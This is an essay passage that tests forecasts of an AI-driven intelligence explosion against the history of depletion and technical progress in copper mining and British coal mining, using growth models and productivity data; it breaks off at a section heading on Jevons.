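# When technology has outrun depletion: what mining and energy history can tell forecasts of an intelligence explosion

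## How AI forecasters came to ask about mines and oil fields

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the better systems do that research faster, and advances that once took years arrive in months. Forecasters disagree about whether this can happen, and much of their disagreement is about whether AI can speed up AI research faster than the easy improvements run out.

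Miners have long faced a version of the same question. They dig the richest and shallowest deposits first because those pay best, so later tonnes tend to come from poorer or deeper rock. Depletion is the resulting rise in cost or difficulty, and it can affect a mine with centuries of ore still in the ground. In metal mining it shows up as a fall in the ore grade, which is the share of the wanted metal in the rock. A copper miner has to dig and crush 50 tonnes of rock for every tonne of copper in it at a grade of 2%, and 200 tonnes at 0.5%. Bigger trucks and better chemistry can offset this by making 200 tonnes of poor rock cheaper to treat than 50 tonnes of rich rock used to be. They can also enlarge the reserves, the known part of a resource that is profitable to extract with present technology and prices, even in a year with no new discoveries.

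Forecasters use the term reference class for a set of past cases from which they estimate how a new case is likely to turn out. Nobody has yet handed AI research over to AI completely, so forecasters have no matching past case. But for a century or more, better techniques have made mining and drilling easier while depletion has made them harder, and there are figures for both effects.

The question has become pressing because AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic. The share of the company's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI carried out on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to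 26% by August. Chan and colleagues put diminishing returns first among the frictions that could still prevent an explosion, ahead of shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time.

### Good's argument and what it left out

I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

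Critics have disputed the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and the next step may be harder. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives an example in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. After a time T, intelligence is roughly T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Machines keep designing better machines forever, as Good supposed, but there is no explosion. The post considers it plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those seen in chess.

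Good's argument therefore depends on a number he did not supply. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is roughly how much more thinking power a system gains by using what it has to improve itself.

### Ideas as ore

Economists have measured something close to this among human researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yields of the main American crops grew at a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort on them rose sixfold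 to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same measure to company data from China and Germany and also found that research productivity had declined.

The philosopher David Thorstad used this finding to argue against Good in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the wait between catches grows from minutes to weeks. One of his examples is drug development, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad sees no reason to expect improving AI to be an exception.

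Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes that ideas have become scarce, drawing on patent counts by Teresa Fort and colleagues. Since 1977 the average American company's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about half, though the data are too noisy to make the rise certain. The number of breakthrough patents per research dollar, counting patents whose text resembles later ones but not earlier ones, has tripled. On this account researchers invent as well as ever, but markets have become worse at moving business towards the companies with the best inventions. This objection matters for productivity across a whole economy, which depends on who adopts which inventions. It matters less for Moore's law, where progress is measured by a physical property of the product. It may also matter less inside an AI company, which can apply its own improvements to its own systems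 without waiting for customers.

Holden Karnofsky makes the comparison with mining most plainly in *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, where he asks why a far larger and better educated population has not produced more Beethovens and Darwins. He considers three possible explanations: some earlier age was better at innovation (the "golden age" hypothesis), critics overrate the past ("bad taste"), or ideas naturally get harder to find, in art as in science ("innovation as mining"). In his data, the number of acclaimed figures in art and science per head of population held fairly steady from 1400 to 1950. A decline appears only after he adjusts for how many people had the education and health to compete, and he concedes that this adjustment is rough. He favours mining as the main explanation because output per potential innovator tends to peak early in a field's life and then fall, with few of the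 late peaks that a golden age would produce.

In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky argues that stagnation is the default, and that the most likely way to escape it is to have more minds at work, through a larger population, more people with the chance to do research, or AI. Although he has argued strongly that ideas are like ore, he thinks advanced AI could set off an explosion in innovation.

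Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, accepts that ideas get harder to find but disputes the pessimistic conclusion. In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, he writes that this has been happening since the Stone Age, and that progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers if nothing had offset it. Progress sped up instead, because people also got better at finding ideas, with more researchers, better education and better tools. He extends the mining metaphor to make the point. People still extract copper from lower-grade ores and find new oil fields when old ones run out, and in the same way they can solve harder problems and open new fields of research, such as computing, when progress in old ones slows. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a five-point summary of this position, treats the recent slowdown as an aberration in a long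 history of acceleration.

The forum post *Science is mining, not foraging* adds that digging exposes new rock. Isaac Newton could not have worked on today's problems or with today's instruments, because the research that produced them had not yet been done. So research can get easier over time as well as harder.

Crawford's history is good evidence that the finders have often outpaced depletion, but it is less clear what resources they used to do it. He reads the growth models as showing that exponential growth requires research inputs that also grow exponentially. For most of history they did, because better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. But an industry can also get its growing inputs from outside, and whether past industries did so matters greatly to a forecast about AI.

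### Two formulas

For a mine or an oil field, let Q be everything that people have extracted so far and K all the research that they have put into extraction so far. Then, as a simplification,

unit cost ∝ Q^d × K^(−a)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent d measures the strength of depletion: each doubling of Q multiplies the cost of a tonne or a barrel by 2^d. The exponent a measures the power of research: each doubling of K divides the cost by 2^a. For modest growth rates the yearly change is a subtraction,

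growth of unit cost ≈ d × growth of Q − a × growth of K

so cost falls only if a times the growth of K exceeds d times the growth of Q. The formula ignores wages and fuel prices, and it treats d and a as constants, which real deposits need not respect.

When AI systems do AI research, the researchers themselves are part of what improves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and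 if the requirement keeps growing by half each time, every doubling comes sooner than the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

The general version comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a given set of chips can deliver. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, R is the research effort at that moment, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β measures the fishing-out effect, the counterpart of depletion. If β is 0, a fixed research staff keeps improving software at a constant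 percentage rate. If β is between 0 and 1, the same staff adds more to A in absolute terms as A rises, but the percentage gain shrinks. If β is above 1, the absolute gain shrinks too. β is small if research opens up many new ideas, as digging can expose new rock.

Suppose research effort grows at a steady percentage rate. Dividing the equation by A gives software's growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β), which can hold steady only if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Software therefore ends up growing λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. One doubling of research multiplies efficiency by 2^0.8, or 1.74, at r = 0.8 and by 2^1.2, or 2.30, at r = 1.2.

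The gap between 1.74 and 2.30 is small as long as humans do the research, but it becomes decisive once AI does all of it and the number of chips stays fixed. Research effort is then proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. At r = 1.2, a doubling of cumulative research more than doubles this workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner, while at r = 0.8 it less than doubles the workforce and the next doubling comes later. Substituting R = C × A into the equation, where C is the number of chips, gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, though it passes 1 at the same point.) A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, with the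 stock of chips held fixed.

If λ is set to 1 for simplicity and the first doubling takes one month, each further doubling takes 19% longer than the last when r = 0.8, and 11% less time when r = 1.2. Six doublings, a 64-fold gain, take nearly ten months in the slower case and about four and a half in the faster one. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but even an r a little under 1 could bring startling progress within a year. Taken literally, the faster case reaches infinity soon after the ninth month. Ord shows that this would require the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely. He also notes that A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the model describes an explosion of AI labour more than one of AI intellect.

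Under this definition of r, the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of research went with about five doublings of density. The same calculation for crop yields gives 0.2 to 0.3. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, a ratio of about 0.3. Research productivity fell in all of these cases, yet r is above 1 for chips and below 1 for crops and the whole economy. Thorstad's appeal to Moore's law is therefore weaker than it looks, because research productivity in chips fell slowly relative to the progress made. For AI software, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty.

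### Who pays for the research

Moore's law did not lead to an explosion, despite its five doublings, because people rather than transistors did the research. Semiconductor companies kept it going by hiring people and spending money. Hiring and spending can sustain progress in a mine too, and a hypothetical mine shows how misleading the result can be.

Let a = 0.4 and d = 0.8, and suppose cumulative research grows by 10% a year and cumulative extraction by 5%. Research lowers the unit cost by 0.4 × 10 = 4% a year and depletion raises it by 0.8 × 5 = 4%, so the cost stays level. Anyone looking at fifty years of these costs would conclude that technology had offset depletion. Suppose funders then lose interest and the growth of cumulative research slows to 2% a year. Research now lowers the cost by only 0.8% a year while depletion still raises it by 4%, so the cost rises by about 3.2% a year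 and doubles in 22 years, even though the rock and the researchers' skill haven't changed.

A level cost is therefore no evidence for an r above 1 if growing outside research paid for it. The mine got no net gain in productivity from all that research, and its gains did nothing to enlarge the next year's research. An AI system left to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would have no sponsor to add 10% a year. Its research effort would grow exactly as fast as its own improvements allowed. Crawford's copper example, taken alone, does not distinguish between these situations. (The two formulas also differ in what does the depleting: extraction in the first, discovery in the second. A mining company can go on researching while its pit stands idle, but AI researchers use up the easy improvements by finding them.)

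To bear on AI, then, a resource case has to answer three questions.

1. **Did the cost per unit fall?** This tells which term of the extraction formula was larger. If the cost rose, depletion won, however impressive the machinery.

2. **Did that need growing outside inputs?** Outside inputs are the money, labour, energy or research that an industry receives from the rest of the economy and does not generate through its own gains. Extra revenue from a higher price counts as outside money, because customers are paying more for the same tonne. If costs fell only while such inputs grew, the record shows what a well-funded industry can do and leaves open what would have happened without the funding.

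3. **Did the gains supply the next round of inputs?** This is the mining counterpart of research effort that grows with A. Cheaper coal that runs the pumps that drain the coal mine would count, and so would savings that pay for the next round of research. The size of the return matters too, since a loop that gives back less than the next step costs will slow down, as the toy model's fizzle does.

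## Copper: a century of falling ore grades

Crawford's example was copper, and its records go back far enough to test it. Copper is also scarce. 911 Metallurgist's *Copper Resources and Technology* (2016) reports that commercial copper ores contain 0.5% to 6% copper, 100 to 1,000 times the average for the earth's crust. Iron and aluminium ores need only 3 to 10 times their crustal averages. So copper miners depend on unusual rock, and they have been using up the best of it for centuries.

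### Grade, output and price

The economist Phillip Crowson traced ore grades back to the Cornish mines of the 1770s, and Arizona Geology (2012) summarises his figures. *Copper Mining and Ore Dressing* (Barger and Schurr, 1944) covers the United States up to 1939. *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed?* (Wellmer, Scholz and Bastian, 2023) and the consultancy AME provide world figures.

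| Date | Place | Copper per tonne of ore | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770s | Cornwall | 12.17% | Arizona Geology |
| 1880 | United States | 3.00% | Barger and Schurr |
| 1902 | United States | 2.73% | Barger and Schurr |
| 1939 | United States | 1.25% | Barger and Schurr |
| 1959 | World | 1.76% | Wellmer and colleagues |
| 2005 | World | 0.75% | AME |
| 2018 | World | 0.56% | Wellmer and colleagues |
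| 2023 | World | 0.56% | AME |

The Cornish and American figures measure the copper recovered from the ore, while the world figures measure the copper the ore contained. Crowson also warns of large gaps in the data, because many companies did not disclose their numbers. Even with these limitations, it is clear that grades fell.

As grades fell, world mine production of copper rose sixfold, from 3.4 million tonnes in 1959 to 20.6 million in 2018, according to Wellmer and colleagues. Flanagan (2026) estimates 23 million for 2025 in *Copper*, a US Geological Survey summary. Dividing output by grade gives a rough figure for the ore mined, which rose nearly twentyfold, from about 190 million tonnes in 1959 to 3.7 billion in 2018.

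Yet copper's real price, meaning its price adjusted for inflation, fell after the First World War and has stayed roughly at that lower level since, according to Wellmer and colleagues. The swings around that level are large. In 1990 dollars, a pound of copper cost $1.83 in 1970, $0.80 in 1985 and $1.19 in 1995, according to Tilton and Landsberg (1997), in *Innovation, Productivity Growth, and the Survival of the U.S. Copper Industry*. The real price has roughly doubled since the 1990s, according to Philibert and Arndt (2025), in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply*. Flanagan puts the average price on the New York exchange in 2025 at a record $4.80 a pound, not adjusted for inflation, and reports that analysts blamed the latest rise mainly on uncertainty over American tariffs.

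A falling grade is an unreliable measure of depletion, because miners partly choose the grade they mine. When the copper market collapsed in the Depression, American companies returned to their richer ore, and the average yield rose from 1.43% in 1930 to 2.11% in 1933. By 1939 it had fallen to 1.25%. New techniques also lower the average by making poorer rock worth mining. Some of the long decline is therefore a result of technical success.

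### How poor rock came to pay

Most of the world's copper now comes from porphyry deposits, huge bodies of rock with small grains of copper mineral scattered through them. Underground miners had followed rich veins and left the poorer rock behind, but a porphyry has no vein to follow, so miners had to dig up everything. At Bingham Canyon in Utah, where open-pit copper mining began in 1906, they stripped off the barren cover, blasted the hillside in steps and sent the ore to the mill in bulk. An open pit needs no shafts or ventilation. Barger and Schurr cite figures for 1929, excluding mill workers, of 43.8 pounds of copper per hour of work in open pits and 18.8 pounds underground. Open pits supplied 2% of American mined copper in 1907 and 44% in 1936.

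Output per worker per day in American copper mines rose from 88 pounds to 259 between 1914 and 1936. Barger and Schurr attribute only 32 pounds of that 171-pound gain to the move from underground mines to open pits, and the other 139 to improvements within each kind of mine, such as mechanisation. Open pits also left room for larger machines. According to *Long-run availability of mineral commodities* (Humphreys, 2013), the largest mining trucks carried 27 tonnes in the 1960s and 310 tonnes by the late 1990s. Mines that milled at least 10 million tonnes of ore a year supplied 20% of the world's copper in 1970 and 80% in 2000. Much of the later progress in open-pit mining came from this growth in scale. It also came with cheap fuel, since the price of oil fell for a century before the 1970s.

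Froth flotation was more purely an advance in technique. A mill grinds the ore to powder and mixes it with water and chemicals that make the copper minerals stick to air bubbles. The bubbles rise, and workers skim off the foam, which dries into a concentrate of roughly 30% copper. The smelter then heats only three or four tonnes of concentrate for each tonne of copper. American mills recovered between 60% and 75% of the copper in their ore in the early 1900s and about 90% in the 1930s. Raising recovery from 65% to 90% lets a mill get as much copper from a tonne of 0.72% ore as it used to get from a tonne of 1% ore, 6.5 kilograms, without a bigger mill.

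Cheap energy mattered more in the grinding that comes before flotation. Rötzer and Schmidt (2020), in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production*, modelled the energy needed to produce a tonne of copper, including the fuel burned to make the electricity. The electricity that mills use to crush, grind and float a tonne of ore has changed little since the 1930s, but the total energy required fell from 327 to 162 megajoules by the 1970s, largely because another industry, power generation, became more efficient.

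Solvent extraction with electrowinning produces copper without grinding or smelting. Workers trickle weak sulphuric acid through a heap of ore or old mine waste, and the acid dissolves the copper. They mix the liquid with an organic solvent that picks up the copper and leaves most impurities behind. They then wash the copper out of the solvent with stronger acid and pass an electric current through that acid to plate out nearly pure metal. Ranchers Exploration opened the first commercial copper plant of this kind in Arizona in 1968. By 1995 the process cost about 39 cents a pound to run, compared with 60 cents for the traditional method, and supplied 27% of American copper, up from 6% in 1980.

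Scale contributed little to this gain, because a company that leaches an old waste dump does no mining. Energy savings didn't contribute either, since the process uses 64 gigajoules per tonne of copper, about twice as much as smelting and refining, according to figures that Humphreys cites. Much of the technology came from other industries. Engineers had first used solvent extraction for uranium during the Second World War, and the chemical division of General Mills, a food company, developed the solvents for copper. However, the process works poorly on primary sulphides, which hold most of the world's copper, and it does not recover the gold or molybdenum that many copper mines also sell.

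Rötzer and Schmidt's energy totals show how the contest went overall, and they have the advantage of needing no adjustment for inflation:

| Period | Average grade | Energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 1.7% | 70 gigajoules |
| 1970s | 1.3% | 53 gigajoules |
| 2010s | 0.7% | 69 gigajoules |

With 1930s equipment and power stations, ore at 0.7% would have needed more than 110 gigajoules, based on the energy they used per tonne of ore. So eighty years of improvement in mining and electricity generation almost exactly offset the fall in grade. Improvement more than made up for depletion before the 1970s but fell behind afterwards, even though a new smelting method cut the energy used in smelting and refining by about 40%. The energy needed to mine a tonne of ore rose by 62% because pits had become deeper and miners had to move more waste.

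The American record before 1940 is a reason not to read too much into such a turn. Output per worker was about the same in 1921 as in 1889, despite new machinery, and Barger and Schurr describe the contest between technology and depletion in those decades as a draw. Productivity then rose quickly. Over the whole period from 1902 to 1939, output per hour tripled, although the copper content of the ore going to the mills fell by between 45% and 60%. They note that anyone who had studied the industry in the early 1920s would have concluded that depletion had won. Flotation, a technique that would end thirty years of stagnation, already existed by then, but lawsuits had delayed its general use until about 1922 and its effect did not yet show in the figures.

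### The American collapse and revival

In 1970 American mines produced 1.56 million tonnes of copper, 30% of the output of the non-communist world, and employed 37,000 people in mining and milling. By 1985 output had fallen to 1.10 million tonnes, the share to 17% and employment to 13,000. Costs had come down, but the real price of copper had fallen by more than half. The companies asked the government for protection from imports in 1978 and 1984, and the government refused both times. *Business Week* ran a cover story on the death of American mining.

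By 1995 output was 1.89 million tonnes, higher than before the collapse. Tilton and Landsberg show that better deposits contributed almost nothing to the recovery. The only two significant mines to open after 1970 produced 3% of the 1995 total, and the average grade of American ore fell from 0.73% in 1971 to 0.60% in 1993. But the labour needed to produce each tonne fell by more than half between 1980 and 1986. Kennecott shut its Bingham Canyon mine in 1985 after five years of losses and spent $400 million on a crusher inside the pit, a five-mile conveyor belt, a pipeline to the smelter and new mills. Labour productivity there rose by nearly 400%. Other companies used computers to schedule their trucks, and new mine plans across the industry cut the waste removed per tonne of ore from 2.11 tonnes to 1.33.

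Labour productivity overstates the achievement, because a worker with a bigger machine produces more even if the machine costs as much as it saves. Tilton and Landsberg also report Ian Parry's estimates of total factor productivity, which counts capital, energy and purchased materials as well as labour. Between 1980 and 1992 labour productivity nearly tripled, while total factor productivity rose by 58%. Since total factor productivity had fallen by 22% in the previous eight years, the gain from 1972 to 1992 was only 23%, or about 1% a year. These numbers are rough, because Parry had to estimate copper's capital and materials from data on all metal mining. Still, 1% a year is a real improvement in technique, given that the ore was getting worse.

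Some of the recovery had causes other than better technique. Real wages fell by more than a quarter between 1984 and 1989, after a bitter strike in Arizona and pay cuts elsewhere. Seven of the 26 significant mines of 1975 had closed by 1995, which probably raised the average quality of those that remained. Copper prices also rose sharply in the late 1980s. Tilton and Landsberg acknowledge all this but consider the rise in labour productivity particularly important, and they say foreign competition forced it.

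The revival has since reversed. Flanagan estimates American output in 2025 at 1.0 million tonnes, slightly less than at the bottom of the slump in 1985, with 13,000 workers. If the two employment figures cover the same jobs, the average American copper worker now produces no more in a year than forty years ago. Low prices cannot be the reason this time. Mill shutdowns and poorer ore at several mines held back production in 2025. USGS's *Copper* (2025) reports that unstable ground at Bingham Canyon forced the company to change its mining plan in 2024, which left it with poorer ore.

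### High prices or depletion?

*Cyclical and secular determinants of productivity* (Tilton, 2014) describes a decade in which both labour productivity and total factor productivity fell in copper, iron ore and coal mining across much of the world, not only in the United States. Many people in the industry concluded that technology could no longer keep up with depletion.

Tilton disagrees, attributing most of the fall in productivity to the boom in demand and the jump in prices it caused. High prices make normally unprofitable mines profitable, so companies open poor deposits and dig the poor parts of good ones. This lowers average productivity even though techniques have not worsened and no good deposit has run out. As evidence, he cites aluminium, whose real price did not jump in the 2000s and whose productivity did not fall much.

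Aluminium alone would be weak support, because it is so common in the earth's crust that depletion has little effect on its miners. Iron ore supports his argument better, because iron is nearly as common, yet its price did jump and its mining productivity did fall.

The cost figures also partly fit his view. According to *Early stage copper projects have grades one-third below operating mines*, an article on Mining.com, the average operating cost per tonne of copper ore rose from $14 in 2007 to $21 in 2017, not adjusted for inflation. A lower grade means less copper in each tonne of ore, but it does not make the tonne more expensive to mine, so something else, such as fuel, wages or deeper pits, must have raised the cost. Deeper pits are a form of depletion, however, and the article's figures do not separate their effect from that of other causes.

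Tilton's explanation fits AME's grades less well. Between 2005 and 2023, the average grade at mines working sulphide ore fell from 0.78% to 0.52% in open pits and from 1.39% to 0.96% underground, so the decline was not just a shift from rich underground ore to poor surface ore. AME attributes it partly to new low-grade mines, as Tilton would expect, and partly to falling grades at some of the largest old mines, which looks more like depletion. If prices stay low for long, grades should recover under Tilton's explanation, as they did in the 1930s and early 1980s, but should recover much less if the best ore has gone.

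### A long price trend that depends on the index

Over longer periods, economists usually look at copper's real price. Its apparent fall over the past century and more has been a standard argument that technology outpaces depletion. The argument depends on an accurate inflation index, and indexes tend to overstate inflation, for instance when they miss improvements in the quality of goods. Overstating inflation makes the real price of copper appear to fall faster than it did.

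Small errors become large over such a period. A study posted by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) corrects long-run oil prices by taking 0.75 or 1.25 percentage points a year off the index. Over 130 years, an error of 0.75 points understates the final price relative to the first by a factor of 2.6, and an error of 1.25 points by a factor of five.

In *The Real Real Price of Nonrenewable Resources*, Svedberg and Tilton corrected the inflation index used to calculate the real price of copper from 1870 to 2000. With the standard index, the price trend is significantly downward. The published version, *The Real, real price of nonrenewable resources* (2006), reports that with a corrected index the trend is either flat or significantly upward, depending on the size of the correction. They conclude that real prices are weaker evidence than people had assumed that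 resources are becoming more plentiful.

Tilton thus helped to weaken a popular argument for his own optimism, since the price alone does not show whether copper was getting cheaper or dearer over those 130 years. But a flat price while the ore became several times poorer still means that better techniques made up for a great deal of the depletion.

### Are the old advantages running out?

Humphreys argues that three things held costs down in the twentieth century and that all three are fading. The first is increasing scale. Another elevenfold increase in truck capacity would mean trucks that carry 3,400 tonnes. Mines also cannot keep growing unless explorers find ever larger ore bodies, but recent finds appear to be smaller and poorer. The second is cheap energy, which makes up between 15% and 30% of the cash cost of producing metal and no longer gets steadily cheaper. The third is the opening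 of new mining regions, as when Chile, Peru and Indonesia let in foreign investors in the 1980s and 1990s. The boom of the 2000s paid for a huge increase in exploration, but explorers found no new region of that size.

Humphreys adds that a new copper mine used to cost about $5,000 per tonne of yearly capacity, and that by 2013 large ones cost between $10,000 and $20,000. He acknowledges that the boom caused some of this increase, since builders and equipment cost more when every company wants them at once.

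Philibert and Arndt, writing for the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), are more hopeful. They note that copper reserves tripled from 325 million tonnes in 1995 to about a billion in 2023, while yearly output more than doubled. They expect demand to double by 2050 with the average grade falling only to about 0.53%, and they doubt that the energy needed per tonne will rise. Their optimism depends on techniques at various stages of readiness. Leaching primary sulphides from waste rock could add 5 million tonnes of output by 2035, and breaking rock with pulses of electricity could cut the power needed for crushing and grinding by up to 80%.

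The growth in reserves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real price roughly doubled over the same period, and a higher price turns poor rock into reserves without any new technique. Companies also have little reason to prove more ore than they will soon need. Humphreys's figures give 43 years of copper reserves at the 2011 rate of output, and Flanagan's figures for 2025 also give 43 years (980 million tonnes of reserves and 23 million of output). This ratio reflects how far ahead companies plan more than how much copper is left.

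The two sides agree on much. Philibert and Arndt accept that explorers are finding fewer deposits despite spending much more, and that copper has become more expensive, though they call it broadly affordable. Humphreys thinks the copper is there but people will probably have to pay more for it. The price since 2013 fits Humphreys's view better. The case for IFRI's view depends mostly on techniques that mines have not yet widely adopted.

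AME expects the world's average grade to hold at around 0.56% for the next five years. But early-stage projects have grades about a third below those of operating mines, and even the best old mines are declining. Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, still milled ore with a grade of about 1.03% in 2024. Rough & Polished reports that its operator, BHP, may have to invest between $10.7 billion and $14.7 billion in its Chilean copper projects over ten years, and that even with that investment BHP expects its yearly copper output to fall by about 300,000 tonnes by the end of the decade, largely because of Escondida.

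### The three questions

The cost of producing a unit of copper fell for much of the twentieth century, but it has not fallen since about 2000. Tilton and Landsberg estimate that the operating cost of a pound of copper in the non-communist world, after subtracting income from by-products, fell from 87 cents in 1972 to 58 cents in 1993, in 1990 dollars. Even if the price index they used overstated inflation by 1.25 percentage points a year, the cost would still have fallen by about 13%. These figures exclude the cost of capital.

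Copper mining's gains depended largely on growing inputs from outside the industry. Better power stations, cheap oil, larger trucks and the chemistry of solvent extraction all came at least partly from other industries, and the expansion since 2000 has relied on customers paying about twice as much for copper. Outside inputs don't explain all of the gains, since total factor productivity in American copper mining rose in the 1980s. But Parry's productivity estimates count labour, capital and materials without counting research separately, so they cannot show how much research each percentage point of growth required.

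**The gains only weakly supplied the next round of inputs.** Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, American producers' running costs fell by 43 cents a pound and the copper price fell by 64 cents, so customers received more than the whole saving. Kennecott began rebuilding its Bingham Canyon mine after five years of losses, so the mine's recent profits did not pay for the work. Leaching came closest to a feedback loop, because earlier mining had left dumps that still contained copper, and sulphur captured by smelters supplied cheap acid to dissolve it. But leaching uses up the old dumps, and more material then has to be mined.

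## British coal: a fuel that powered its own mines

Coal looks more like a feedback loop than any other resource industry, because a coal mine, unlike a copper mine, can run on what it produces. In eighteenth-century Britain, the main obstacle to deeper mining was water, and the engines that pumped it out burned the coal that the miners dug.

### Coal, water and steam

The loop began with depletion. By the 1740s miners in north-east England had exhausted many of the shallow, easy seams, and the deeper pits that replaced them tended to flood. Mines on high ground could drain through tunnels, but large, deep mines took in more water than tunnels could carry away. The steam pump that Thomas Savery patented in 1698 could raise water only 80 feet, according to Rebus Community, a publisher of open textbooks.

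Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 did better. It filled a cylinder with steam, then cooled the steam to water, leaving a partial vacuum. Air pressure pushed a piston into the vacuum, which rocked a beam that worked a pump in the shaft. Miners could then reach deeper coal and burn some of it in the engine. If cheap coal also encouraged people to build more and better engines, each round of mining and engine building would make the next one easier.

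Newcomen's engine wasted fuel because it cooled and reheated its cylinder at every stroke. James Watt, who patented his improved engine in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. Later engineers saved more coal by raising the steam pressure. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives the results:

| Date | Type of engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Yearly cost of one horsepower |
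|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | Newcomen | 30 lb | £33.50 |
| 1800 | Watt | 12.5 lb | £20.40 |
| 1850 | High pressure | 5 lb | £13.40 |
| 1910 | Very high pressure | 2 lb | £4.00 |

The costs are in the money of the day. The first is for an engine at a mine, and the others are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal.

Meanwhile, pits went much deeper. At Dukinfield, near Manchester, miners reached coal at 2,150 feet in 1859, after almost ten years of digging. But by 1800 the engines still burned only about a tenth of England's coal output, according to an estimate cited in Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*.

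### How much did mining technique contribute?

The coalfield of north-east England, which supplied London, increased its yearly output twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s. Over the same period the price of coal in London fell from 36 shillings a ton to about 21, in 1860s money. Savings on shipping and taxes, rather than better mine pumps, account for the whole fall. Shipping and taxes had made up about 17 of the 23 shillings, in the money of the time, that a Londoner paid for a ton in the 1740s. Clark and Jacks show in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869* that the price at the pithead, before shipping and taxes, rose from 4.7 to 10.7 shillings a ton. Prices in general rose by 57%, so the real increase was about 46%.

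The pithead price rose moderately during this large expansion, and the price and output data fit two explanations. Deeper coal may have cost only a little more to mine, so miners could expand output without much new technique. Or it may have been far more expensive to mine with the methods of the 1740s, and better technique offset most of the extra cost.

Clark and Jacks tried to separate them by looking at what mine operators paid landowners for each ton. If landowners had expected coal to become much more expensive as miners went deeper, those with easy seams would have held out for high rents. At an interest rate of 4.5%, it pays to leave coal in the ground if the rent per ton will double within fifteen years. In a simulation with steeply rising costs, rents in the 1740s would have been 3.5 shillings a ton, or 42% of the pithead price. Actual rents averaged about a third of a shilling.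 Some landowners took money to keep their coal in the ground. A group of coal owners called the Grand Allies paid £300 a year from 1734 to 1776 to keep one colliery near the Tyne closed. Its owner would have kept it closed without payment if a large rise in prices had been expected.

The simulation assumes that landowners expected no change in technique. This weakens the test, because an owner who expected better pumps to keep deep coal cheap would also have accepted a low rent. The narrow range of rents is stronger evidence. In every decade the highest rent in the sample was less than 30% of the average pithead price, which suggests that costs differed little between the seams then in use. It is weaker evidence about the deeper coal that nobody had yet reached.

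Clark and Jacks estimate that total factor productivity in the north-eastern mines grew by about 0.1% a year. The estimate is rough, since their figures by decade give 0.06% a year from the 1740s but 0.17% from the 1760s. Even so, it is far below their figures of 3.1% for cotton textiles and 0.9% for iron and steel. It is also a lower bound on the improvement in technique, because it assumes that the seams of the 1860s were as good as those of the 1740s. If they were worse, technique improved faster than the estimate suggests, and depletion offset part of the gain.

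They credit the growth in output mainly to a larger and richer population, demand from iron makers, cheaper transport and lower taxes. The published version, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007), also puts demand ahead of innovation in mining. Some historians reply that this undervalues steam, since horses could not have drained the deepest pits. Deep mining may have needed engines, but a feedback loop should have made coal progressively cheaper to mine as the engines improved, and it did not.

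### Jevons's forecast

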